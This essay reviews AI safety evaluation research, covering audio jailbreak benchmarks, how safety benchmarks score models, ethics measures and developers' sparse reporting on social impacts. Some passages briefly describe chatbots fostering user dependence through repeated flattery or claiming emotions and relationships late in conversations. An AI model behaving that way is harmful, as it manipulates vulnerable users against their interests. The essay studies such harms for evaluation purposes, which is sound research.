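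Many evaluators grade outputs with a proprietary model that outsiders cannot inspect and that the developer may change between evaluations. A model grader's answers also vary from run to run, which makes results harder to reproduce. If the grader and the tested model come from the same family, they may fail to recognize the same errors, so the grader will pass errors it should catch.

Weidinger and colleagues add that model graders are less useful for finding what a system leaves out or does poorly. A grader may readily detect a slur in an answer, but it is less likely to detect that users who write in Swahili receive shorter and less useful answers than users who write in English, unless the test compares the two groups. The researchers recommend checking a model's grades against human ratings or an established test before relying on them.

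### Audio benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Audio has received much more attention since the audits. *AudioTrust* (2025), a benchmark for models that process speech and other sounds, covers fairness, hallucination (making things up), safety, privacy, robustness and authentication (whether speakers are who they claim to be). It includes open-source and closed models.

*A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) describes AudioTrust as the first comprehensive benchmark of trustworthiness for audio language models, with 18 experimental set-ups and nine metrics specific to audio. These metrics could detect problems that might not appear in a transcript. The survey also covers JALMBench, which has more than 50,000 audio samples for testing whether an attacker can use sound to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers can use JALMBench to compare methods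 of attack and defence across models.

Other new benchmarks test audio for problems already known from text. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* notes that a model may behave safely in English but break its rules in languages with less training data. Accents add a further difficulty in audio. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for fairness, safety and trustworthiness, which includes a benchmark of spoken jailbreaks in several languages and accents.

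By May 2026, there were enough audio benchmarks to compare in detail. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) records whether each one covers AudioTrust's six dimensions and general skills such as perception and reasoning. A benchmark counts as covering a dimension only if it includes examples, annotations or metrics for it, so a mention in the introduction is not enough. One benchmark, by Feng and colleagues, tests safety under emotional variations, which a test based on transcripts would miss.

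This is clear progress, but much of it addresses a different problem from the one the audits identified. All four audio evaluations in the audits covered models that generate sound or the sound they produce. JALMBench and the spoken jailbreaks test how a model responds when an attacker plays sound to it. A model could resist every such attack and still imitate a stranger's voice on request, or sound fluent in one dialect and clumsy in another.

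Scoring often still depends on words. For AudioBench, a general benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the 2026 survey lists three metrics: the error rate in transcribed words, a measure of how closely one text matches another, and grades from a language model. These metrics suit a test of whether a model has understood a recording, but they would be a poor way to judge a cloned voice or a threatening tone.

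The 2025 survey of automatic evaluation describes the audio benchmarks AudioTrust and JALMBench but also concludes that safety evaluation for audio "remains narrowly focused". Both benchmarks score models, so a new audit would place them at the capability layer. They reduce the shortage of evaluations for non-text output, but they don't measure how people respond to a synthetic voice.

The evidence on video and combined outputs is less clear. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, published in July 2025, still reports a shortage of frameworks for audio, images, video and combinations of them. But it apparently relies on the 2024 audit's total, so it is weak evidence about work published after that audit. There appears to be no newer count of video evaluations, and the audits' figure of zero covers only the period up to December 2023.

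## Later reviews of safety benchmarks and ethics measures

Nobody appears to have repeated the repository audits, but other teams have since reviewed parts of the same literature. Some looked at how benchmarks calculate scores, while others looked at which datasets developers use or how close a measure comes to the harm it is about. Their percentages can't be treated as updates to the audits' figures because each team had its own rules about what to include.

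### How safety benchmarks keep score

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks. They searched leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and a large preprint library, for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and at least one related term, such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They then read the abstracts and kept English-language papers that introduced a benchmark meant to help prevent or reduce harm from AI.

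Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on binary outcomes, where each answer passes or fails and the score is the proportion that pass. This makes models easy to compare, but a mild insult and instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and the developers of only 14 of these justified the levels, for instance with earlier research or industry standards. The other developers used their own judgement, had a language model assign the levels, or gave no reason.

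Yu and colleagues also object when developers describe these proportions as probabilities. A model that fails five of 100 prompts has a 5% failure rate on those prompts, but the chance that it fails a real user depends on what users ask. For 94% of the benchmarks, the developers acknowledge some uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, but few run the test several times or vary the wording of the prompts.

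Another of the review's main figures, 66%, is probably the share of benchmarks that came without a clear account of their limits. Yu and colleagues write that only 72 benchmarks (34%) explicitly specify the risks they "uncover", which sounds as if the developers of the rest never explained what they were testing. But the review uses the figure to support a recommendation to document blind spots, and one of its examples of good practice is a warning that test questions may have leaked into training data.

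The team also sorted the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management tool that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. Of the benchmarks, 170 (81%) test for familiar risks with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new versions of familiar problems, for example by automatically varying an attack. Five cover problems that researchers understand well but rarely treat as safety issues, such as a model's poor performance on data unlike its training data. The last two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw. It is unclear how many benchmarks this group should contain, since researchers can hardly write a fixed test for a risk that nobody has imagined. Exploratory methods such as open-ended red teaming are better suited to finding such risks.

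### What the stopping rule means for the percentages

Yu and colleagues labelled benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped adding patterns, a point known in qualitative research as saturation. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 added no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to confirm this.

Saturation is a good reason to think the team had seen the main kinds of benchmark, but it doesn't show how common each kind is. Similarly, interviews with 30 patients might be enough to list the common complaints about a hospital, but if 12 of the 30 complained about the food, it doesn't follow that 40% of all patients would.

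The percentages may not apply to safety benchmarks in general, because the team describes choosing the 210 in successive batches rather than at random. If the early batches came mostly from the best-known conferences, for example, the results would describe those conferences better than the rest of the field. Even a random sample of that size from a much larger literature would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points in either direction for the 79% figure and 6.4 for the 66% figure.

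A review can also miss rare kinds of benchmark. Even with random selection, a kind that makes up 1% of the literature would have about a 60% chance of being absent from the last 50 benchmarks and a 12% chance of being absent from all 210. The two benchmarks in the smallest Rumsfeld group are therefore weak evidence of how many of that kind exist.

The labels also involve judgement. Two members of the team first labelled ten items separately and discussed their differences. The whole team then divided the work, and a second author checked each person's labels. Their description of the process includes no rate of agreement.

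Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as "indicative trends", but report that the main patterns appeared across safety areas and publication venues well before they stopped sampling. This makes the large majorities fairly believable. The sample would have to be very unusual for binary scoring to be a minority practice, although the true share could easily be 70% or 85%.

### From a failure rate to exposure

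A model's failure rate describes its answers to a chosen set of prompts. To estimate how often users would receive harmful content, Yu and colleagues combine it with the share of real requests that are of the same kind:

*calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use*

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. In an existing benchmark, it refused 80.6% of the requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those concerning violence or extremism, so it looks about equally safe in both areas. But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT, sexual content made up 5.93% of requests and violence or extremism 0.79%. For every 1,000 requests of any kind, the formula gives about 11.5 harmful answers involving sexual content and 1.2 involving violence or extremism, a nearly tenfold difference. (A table in the main text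 attaches these results to the wrong categories, but the appendix has them right.)

The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts are about as hard to refuse as the requests people actually make. WildChat's users may also differ from other users. Yu and colleagues present the method as a demonstration rather than a precise estimate of risk.

In a second demonstration, the team tested chatbots on simulated conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that resulted in injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the team estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they put ChatGPT's reach among teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%.

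This is more informative for a health authority than two identical failure rates. But the estimate combines a test of the model with population statistics, and Yu and colleagues caution that it does not give the number of teenagers harmed. A language model graded the answers, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of only 30. The test would probably still belong to the capability layer under the audits' definitions, because nobody measured what happened to teenagers after they read an answer.

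### Harms that build up over a conversation

Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks (68%) use isolated single turns, in which the evaluator sends a model one prompt and scores one reply. In a multi-turn test, the conversation continues, so the evaluator can also examine how the model's behaviour changes.

A single-turn test is adequate for detecting a slur or a false statement, which an evaluator can recognize in one reply. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is inadequate for what the paper calls interaction harms, such as manipulation, overreliance and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. These harms develop through repeated use, so a single-turn test can miss them.

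Some harmful behaviour is compositional, meaning that each reply seems harmless but the repetition has a worrying effect. For example, a companion chatbot's remark that it enjoys a user's company is friendly if made once. If the chatbot repeats it every evening as the user describes cancelling plans with friends, it may encourage them to withdraw. A grader who sees the replies one at a time could pass all of them.

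Other behaviour is emergent, appearing only after several turns. In earlier research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, models claimed to have a self, emotions or a relationship with the user disproportionately often later in a conversation. A test that ends after the first reply would underestimate how humanlike users find such a model.

Longer tests don't solve the problem if the simulated user is always an attacker. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, existing multi-turn tests tend to be red teaming or automated attacks that assume malicious intent. These attacks try to get the model to produce something forbidden. A lonely person may never ask for anything forbidden, so a model could resist every attack and still make that person more dependent on it.

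Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern in *SafetyPrompts*, a review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. In the 2025 conference version, they count 13 datasets since August 2023 designed to get past a model's safety training. They think such tests may resemble the behaviour of sophisticated attackers but miss the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm.

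Ibrahim and colleagues' claim that multi-turn tests are mostly adversarial is plausible, but they base it on Röttger's review and the 2023 audit rather than a new count. Neither source reports how many multi-turn tests simulate attackers and how many simulate ordinary users. In Yu and colleagues' review, about a third of the benchmarks do more than send isolated prompts. Some of these may test AI agents carrying out tasks rather than chatbots in conversation, and the review doesn't classify them by the simulated user's intent.

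Ibrahim and colleagues also extend the claim to evaluations with human subjects. This extension fits the repository less well, since only four of the 28 entries at the human interaction layer use benchmarking or adversarial testing. It fits better if red teamers count as human subjects.

Even tests that use long, friendly conversations have two other weaknesses. Evaluators usually write prompts for a generic user, although models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to. Researchers have found that models respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. Most tests also record only what the model says, not how it affects the user.

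Ibrahim and colleagues call an evaluation interactive if it follows an exchange over several turns or measures how using a model affects people over time. A program can conduct one by playing a realistic, responsive user, but having a volunteer rate single replies doesn't qualify. This distinction is separate from the three layers, since a simulated conversation with no human participant is interactive but still tests only the model.

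The authors suggest first using experiments with people to establish which model behaviours cause which effects. Evaluators could then look for those behaviours with cheap automated tests, so not every test would need volunteers. For example, if an experiment showed that a certain kind of flattery increases dependence, developers could measure how often each new model uses it. They would need to repeat the experiment periodically, because people may become used to the flattery or respond differently to a new product.

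### From a system's attributes to someone's experience

Research on AI ethics has the same gap between what is tested and how AI affects people and society. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles. They searched two libraries of computing research for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, then added papers from citations and expert recommendations. They screened 1,618 papers and kept the 257 that were peer-reviewed and proposed a measure for at least one of 11 principles, including fairness, privacy and dignity.

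The team borrowed a chain of concepts from system safety, the field that the argument for testing more than the model comes from. An attribute is an observable property, such as the share of loan applications that a system approves in each group. A criterion sets an acceptable limit. For example, one common rule is that a disadvantaged group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If an attribute fails to meet its criterion, the system may be in a hazardous state. Harm occurs when the system makes someone's life worse, for example by unfairly denying a family a mortgage.

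Rismani and colleagues do not report what percentage of measures assess harm itself. They labeled every measure with the type of harm it is relevant to, based largely on how the original paper presented it, but the label does not mean that anyone observed that harm. They found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

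One example is the HONEST score, the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It measures a hazard, but to measure the harm, researchers would also have to find out who read the completions and how they were affected.

Only 213 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that stated one discussed what the threshold should be. None of the 257 papers discussed using its measures for long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or emissions through training and deployment.

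Rismani and colleagues recorded which parts of a system each measure assessed. Some measures assessed more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Part of the system | Measures | Share of all 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% |
| Output | 337 | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 201 | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 128 | 16.2% |

The 25.4% for interaction is much higher than the audits' share for the human interaction layer, but the two figures are based on different counts. A study that gives volunteers three questionnaires can contribute three measures here but might appear only once in the repository. Well over half of the interaction measures concern trust or transparency, such as whether people say they trust a system or understand its decisions. These measures can be useful, but people may trust a poor system or believe they understand one when they don't.

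Of the measures, 137 (17.3%) depend on what people report about themselves. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell which hazards or harms these measures indicate. They don't recommend optimising a system for good ratings, but they think ignoring people's perceptions could mean missing signs of harm.

The labels for types of harm, by contrast, could lead a reader to overestimate how many measures belong to the systemic impact layer. Rismani and colleagues placed 205 measures, about a quarter of the total, under "social system" harm. All of them concern either environmental damage or how well people can understand a system, and none concerns cultural, socioeconomic or political harm. Many of the measures about understanding test only a model. For example, one records how much a model's performance falls when researchers hide the features that supposedly explain its decisions.

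Two researchers labelled the first 100 measures independently and then agreed on an approach. The lead author labelled most of the rest, so the results depend heavily on one person's judgement. The review also appeared in October 2025, but it covers slightly older literature than the second audit. It mostly concerns systems built for specific tasks, such as recommending music or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, so it shows that before chatbots were in wide use, measures captured little of the harm people experienced. It doesn't show whether this has changed since.

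### Many datasets, few in use

Röttger and colleagues examined which tests are available and which ones developers use. They included only text datasets that anyone can download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. To find them, they published an initial list online, asked other researchers for additions, and followed the references in the papers behind each dataset. They didn't rely on a keyword search because many relevant datasets don't mention "safety".

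The first version of the review covered 102 datasets published by 1 March 2024. Röttger and colleagues checked the launch documents of 31 leading language models and found that developers had used only 12 of the datasets. The conference version covered 144 datasets published by 17 December 2024. Developers of a newer group of 29 leading models had used 14 of them.

| | First version | Conference version |
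|---|---|---|
| Open safety datasets | 102 | 144 |
| Last date for datasets | 1 March 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
| Leading model releases examined | 31 | 29 |
| Date of the model ranking | 12 March 2024 | 25 July 2024 |
| Open safety datasets used in those releases | 12 | 14 |
| Datasets used only once | 7 | 6 |

Developers used a small selection of the available datasets. TruthfulQA, the 2022 benchmark of false answers, was the most common choice in both versions. The change from 12% to 10% in the table doesn't establish that developers' use declined, because the conference version's list of models ends almost five months before its list of datasets. Developers could not have used some of those datasets when they launched the models. Even in the first version, many of the datasets were newer than some of the models.

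Developers may also have had their own tests. Of the 16 releases in the conference version that reported safety results, 11 used undisclosed datasets, which Röttger and colleagues could not count. Launch documents are therefore an incomplete record of what a company tested, which also affects reviews of developers' reports. Both counts cover a period before most current models existed, and there appears to be no later count that uses the same method.

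The review gives more detail on where the test material comes from. Humans wrote 70 of the 144 datasets by hand, and the writers were mostly the same people who published them. Language models generated all the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took at least some material from older ones.

Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and models. Röttger and colleagues doubt that templates and generated prompts can reproduce the variety and messiness of real requests. They recommend using collections of real conversations, as some newer datasets do. This would make tests more realistic, but the tests would still evaluate only the model.

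### What a benchmark-only review can find

Yu and colleagues included only papers that introduced a benchmark. Röttger and colleagues included only work with a downloadable dataset that someone could use to prompt a model. Both reviews would therefore mainly find tests of the model, even if there were plenty of research on users and society.

A review limited to benchmarks cannot confirm that studies of users are rare. It could produce the same result for a year with 200 benchmarks and 200 user studies as for a year with 200 benchmarks and only ten user studies. These reviews can show how benchmarks work and what they leave out, such as severity, long conversations or ordinary users.

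The rules allow benchmarks that include human ratings and datasets drawn from volunteers' conversations with a model. But an experiment on whether a chatbot changes people's opinions would qualify only if it also produced a benchmark or a suitable dataset. An economic forecast such as the McKinsey report in the repository would almost never qualify.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, from a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. It compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on work before deployment, particularly alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing.

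This sample isn't restricted to benchmarks, so such a restriction can't explain its emphasis on work before release. But it covers only 11 organisations prominent in AI, so it would not include a study of chatbot users by psychologists elsewhere.

Strauss and colleagues divide work into before and after deployment, which also differs from the three layers. They treat bias as a deployment issue and report that attention to bias has declined, while the audits place most bias tests at the capability layer. A company could therefore publish less on deployment, as they define it, without publishing less about users or society.

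| Review | What it counts | Number | Could a study of users qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Open text datasets for language model safety | 144 | Only if it produced a suitable dataset |
| Yu and colleagues | Safety benchmarks | 210 | Only if it introduced a benchmark |
| Rismani and colleagues | Measures of ethical principles in computing papers | 791 | Yes, if it proposed such a measure |
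| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability papers from 11 organisations | 1,178 | Yes, if it came from one of them |

Rismani and colleagues provide the best support for the audits' count by layer, because they included measures that involve users and still found that most measures examine models or outputs. However, the teams are not entirely separate. Two of the five authors work at Google Research, Google gave the project financial support, and one author also worked on Hutchinson and colleagues' earlier review of machine-learning papers.

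The reviews' findings on harm areas match those of the audits in several places. Of the 25 datasets from 2018 to 2021 in Röttger and colleagues' conference version, 14 deal with social bias, and 13 of those include gender. This is consistent with the audits' finding that bias testing focused disproportionately on gender stereotypes. The lack of socioeconomic measures in Rismani and colleagues' collection also fits the small number of socioeconomic evaluations in the repository.

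The audits covered only publications in English, so they could not measure gaps in language coverage well. Röttger and colleagues did not restrict datasets by language and found that 113 of the 144 (78.5%) contain only English. Another 16 combine English with other languages, and ten contain only Chinese. Because people judge safety differently across cultures, translating English prompts would only partly fill this gap.

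Misinformation is the second-largest harm area in the repository, but Strauss and colleagues list it among the high-risk areas with significant research gaps, along with healthcare, finance, copyright, and persuasive or addictive features. These findings can both be right because the repository counts tests of whether a model makes false statements, while Strauss and colleagues are concerned with what happens once people use AI systems. They recommend giving outside researchers more access to data from deployed systems, which would help those researchers study whether a model's false statements mislead anyone.

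## Audits of what developers report about their own models

Regulators, businesses and ordinary users often rely on the test results in a developer's system card or technical report because rerunning the tests takes computing power and expertise. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how much detail these documents give on matters such as bias, privacy and energy use. It found much less detail than in evaluations by outsiders, and concluded that developers' reporting on some of these matters had declined.

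### How the study scored reports

The team searched for documents between July and October 2025. They collected the launch material for 186 models from more than 50 developers, including large companies, universities and government-backed laboratories. They treated everything a developer published at a model's launch as one report, and models of different sizes released together as one model. They also found 248 later sources, mostly peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of these, and developers produced 17. The other 20 came from developers who had tested both their own models and other companies'.

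The study's seven dimensions come from a 2023 taxonomy by Solaiman and colleagues. The taxonomy's first level covers properties of a model that evaluators can examine before anyone puts it to a particular use, and the second covers effects on people and society. Reuel and colleagues used only the first level.

| Dimension | Example of what a report could include | Release reports with a score of 0 |
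|---|---|---|
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay and working conditions of the people who label training data | 91.9% |
| Privacy and data protection | Whether the model repeats personal details from its training data | 82.8% |
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Whether the model makes harmful associations with a group | 67.2% |
| Disparate performance | Whether the model works worse in some languages or accents | 65.1% |
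| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | 58.6% |
| Financial costs | The cost of the computing power for training | 53.8% |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech or culturally offensive images | 50.0% |

The team scored each report from 0 to 3 on every dimension. They changed the scoring rules for the two kinds of cost because developers don't measure these with benchmarks.

| Score | Most dimensions | Environmental and financial costs |
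|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention, or only a general remark | No information |
| 1 | A vague statement, such as "we check for bias" | A vague statement, or technical details from which a reader could estimate the cost |
| 2 | A concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with little about the method | A concrete figure without a clear account of how the developer calculated it |
| 3 | Enough about the method and its limits for a reader to understand or repeat the test | A concrete figure with its context and calculation |

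A developer that lists only the type of chip and the training time can earn a point each for environmental and financial costs. This is probably why Lightricks and AIForever, which have one model each in the study, scored 1 on both and 0 on everything else. The number of developers who deliberately report on the environment must be lower than it appears from the table.

The scores measure how much detail a developer reports about a test, so a poor test of stereotypes could still earn a 3 if the developer described it thoroughly. Reuel and colleagues chose to establish what developers disclose first, because nobody can judge a test without knowing how it works.

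Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research assigned the scores. A second volunteer independently scored a sample of 390 items, and the two scores matched exactly in 85.4% of cases and differed by at most one point in 96.2%. This gives readers more reason to trust these scores than the labels in the repository audits, which have no comparable agreement figures.

The study isn't fully independent of its subject. Solaiman was one of its advisers, and some members of the research group had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. The team applied the same rules to the whole sample. Hugging Face, which employs both Solaiman and one of the lead authors, averaged 0.43 across the seven dimensions, below the average for all release reports.

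### What developers leave out

Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) contained anything about the people who label data or moderate content. About one in six contained anything about privacy. Across all seven dimensions, two-thirds of the scores for release reports were 0.

Sensitive content scored highest, although half the reports had nothing on it. It was also the most common subject of outside evaluations, accounting for just over half of their scores. The repository audits found a similar concentration on toxic language and bias, though they used a different list of harms and counted differently.

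The averages vary widely between developers. Google's reports averaged 1.30 and Meta's 1.18, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic. The three xAI reports scored 0 on every dimension. American developers averaged 0.72 and Chinese developers 0.31. University groups averaged 0.77 and companies 0.56, but the study includes only eight models from universities.

These figures partly depend on which subjects the study covers. For example, Anthropic averaged more than 1 on both bias and sensitive content but 0 on environmental costs and labour. A low overall average can mean that a company reports little on anything, or that it reports on two or three subjects and ignores the rest.

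### How large the gap with outsiders is

On average, first-party reports scored 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64. The comparison favours third parties because the study selected and scored the two kinds of report differently. The team scored every release report on all seven dimensions, so a developer who wrote nothing about privacy received a 0. They found third-party papers by searching for each subject, so a privacy paper that omitted carbon emissions apparently received no score on that dimension. For labour, the dataset has 186 scores for developers, nearly all of them 0, and none for third parties.

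Leaving out the zeros gives a fairer comparison of detail. The study's averages by sector imply that release reports averaged about 1.7 on the dimensions where they earned any points. This is still well below 2.64, but the gap is less than half what it is with the zeros included. The headline figures reflect both the many subjects developers omit and the lower level of detail they give on the rest.

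The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published after launch. The average for release reports alone is about 0.56. Later reports tend to be fuller. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half later. Such results come too late to help anyone who had to choose a model at launch.

Reuel and colleagues also used a statistical model to adjust for developers' country, type of organisation, openness and date. For six dimensions, the estimated odds of a higher score were between about one-ninth and one-hundredth as large for first-party reports as for third-party reports. The main text extends this result to all seven dimensions, but the study had no third-party reports on labour to compare, and the estimate for that dimension is close to zero with a very wide margin of error. The model also doesn't adjust for the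 difference in how reports entered the study, so the odds probably exaggerate how much more detail a third party would give on the same subject.

The outside reports show that evaluators can do a good deal of testing for bias, hate speech and unequal performance without a developer's help. But they cannot work out from a chatbot's answers how many people labelled its training data or what those people earned.

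Energy use lies somewhere between these cases because researchers can run an open model on their own machines and measure the electricity it uses. All ten Alibaba models in the study are open, meaning that anyone can obtain their weights, the numerical settings a model learns in training. The dataset has 18 outside scores for the environmental impact of these models and none for Anthropic's nine models, which are all closed. But it also has none for DeepSeek's five open models, so access alone doesn't ensure that anyone will measure their impact. Outsiders mostly test well-known American and Chinese models, and less prominent ones may receive little scrutiny from anyone.

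### Whether reporting has declined

Reuel and colleagues report that developers disclose less than they used to, especially about environmental costs and bias. Their quarterly averages support this better for environmental costs than for bias. The average for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.50 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter.

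Each of these averages covers few models. In the third quarter of 2022 there were only four, so one report that scored 3 instead of 0 would have raised the average by 0.75. The 11 models in the third quarter of 2025 scored about 12 points for bias in total. Four reports that covered bias thoroughly, at 3 points each, would produce that total even if the other seven didn't cover it at all.

Combining the quarters into years, with each weighted by its number of models, gives a steadier picture.

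| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | All seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Environmental reporting became less detailed. Reuel and colleagues write that it dropped after the third quarter of 2023, but the average had already fallen to 0.50 by then. It stayed between 0.40 and 0.79 until the end of 2024 and was below 0.30 throughout the first three quarters of 2025. Reporting on bias declined less and did not change further between 2024 and 2025.

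The averages also depend on which developers released models in a given year. Meta's reports averaged 2.75 for environmental costs, while Mistral's and Anthropic's averaged 0. If Meta releases fewer models and its competitors release more, the average falls even when no company changes what it publishes. The growing number of developers could also have lowered the averages.

Comparing a company's successive models avoids this problem. Meta reported detailed bias tests for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but made only vague statements about bias for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues describe similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These cases are better evidence that companies changed their behaviour than the quarterly averages are, but they cover only a few companies.

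Some companies may also have begun to publish results later instead of stopping altogether. Mistral scored 0 for environmental costs at every launch, but the study found that it later published environmental information about Mistral Large, as Google did for Gemini 2.0. These disclosures came between about six months and a year and a half after launch. The averages in the table cover only launch documents, so such a delay would look like a decline.

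### Missing methods and missing incentives

The team interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 to find out why developers report so little. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The main text presents all ten as representatives of model developers, which doesn't fit the three from universities and civil society well. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes.

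Some interviewees said they lacked usable methods. One company employee said that most kinds of social impact had no meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones took a lot of time. Another found sensitive content easier to define and measure than the other dimensions. A university researcher said that bias depends so much on context that no suitable tests exist. A non-profit employee mentioned a shortage of research staff.

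Others described a lack of incentive. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product or affect business results, or "if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and the company played it down because of the political climate. An employee of another company called the environment a "touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

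Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in privacy and labour reporting to a lack of reliable methods. They attribute the gap in environmental reporting to a change in priorities, because developers had reported environmental costs in earlier years and evidently knew how.

The argument about the environment is convincing, though companies face practical obstacles. One interviewee said that some providers of computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes it harder to work out a model's environmental impact. This would explain why some developers never published figures, but not why others stopped publishing them.

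A lack of methods is a weaker explanation for the gaps in reporting on labour. A company needs no new scientific method to state how many people labelled its data, which countries they worked in and what it paid them. Reuel and colleagues list three existing sets of standards for such work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Measuring the psychological effects of moderation is harder, but developers' failure to report even the basic facts suggests that incentives matter here too.

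The dataset has 162 scores from outside evaluations for privacy and 465 for bias, many of them high. If outsiders can run and describe such tests with less access to the models, a lack of methods can't fully explain why most developers report nothing on these topics. The university researcher may have meant that existing tests don't suit every setting in which people use a model, which would be a reason to doubt the results but not to omit them.

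Both causes can also affect the same subject. Sensitive content is relatively easy to measure, and companies worry that an offensive answer could damage their reputation. Either reason would lead a company to test for hate speech before it examined the working conditions of its data labellers. The two causes still call for different remedies. Better tools and standard reporting templates would help developers who don't know how to test for something. Companies that expect bad publicity from the results may need a legal obligation to publish them, or protection from liability if they report in good faith. Reuel and colleagues recommend measures of both kinds.

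Ten interviews can show that people in the field recognise these obstacles, but not how common each obstacle is or which has the greater effect. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and further recommendations, and seven of the ten worked in the United States. They also planned to show interviewees the charts of reporting over time before asking for reasons, so the answers are possible explanations for the trends, not independent evidence that the trends exist.

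### What the seven dimensions leave out

The main limitation of Reuel and colleagues' audit for comparing layers of evaluation is that it excluded people and society from the start. This is the second level of Solaiman's taxonomy, and it covers trust, inequality, the concentration of power, and effects on jobs. A developer that included a year-long study of how a chatbot affects lonely users in its release report would have received no points for it.

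The study can't measure the context gap directly, because most of its scores concern what the repository audits would place at the capability layer, such as stereotypes in a model's answers, leaks of private data and energy use, even though its title refers to "social impacts". Labour is the main exception, because evidence about working conditions has to come from studying workers. The low scores show that developers report little even about model properties they can examine before release. It doesn't follow that they report equally little about users, because some developers publish separate studies of them.

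Reuel and colleagues chose this scope because developers of general-purpose models often don't know how others will use their models. This scope makes the comparison between developers fairer, but it leaves out what the developers of popular chatbots could report because they deal with users directly.

The study also excludes evaluations of dangerous skills. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint reports from developers and outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but left them out because they cover topics such as biological weapons. A release report with a hundred pages on cyberattacks could score 0 on all seven dimensions. Developers could therefore be reporting less detail on bias and the environment while doing more safety testing overall, if they have moved their attention to other risks.

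### What companies disclose after release

The Foundation Model Transparency Index includes some of what Reuel and colleagues leave out. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT use it to score companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. The indicators cover the data and computing power used for training, the model itself, and its use and effects after release.

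*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the economic effects of that use. Most published many evaluations of capabilities and risks but often gave too little detail for others to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although such overlap can inflate scores.

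The index counts disclosures, not evaluations, so a company may score low on usage and impact even if it has studied its users thoroughly and kept the results private. The low scores are still relevant to the upper layers. Without basic information about who uses a model and for what, outside researchers will find it hard to choose which groups to study or to tell whether their volunteers resemble real users.

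The fall from 58 to about 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results by Stanford's CRFM, the centre that runs the project, reports that the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the apparent fall.

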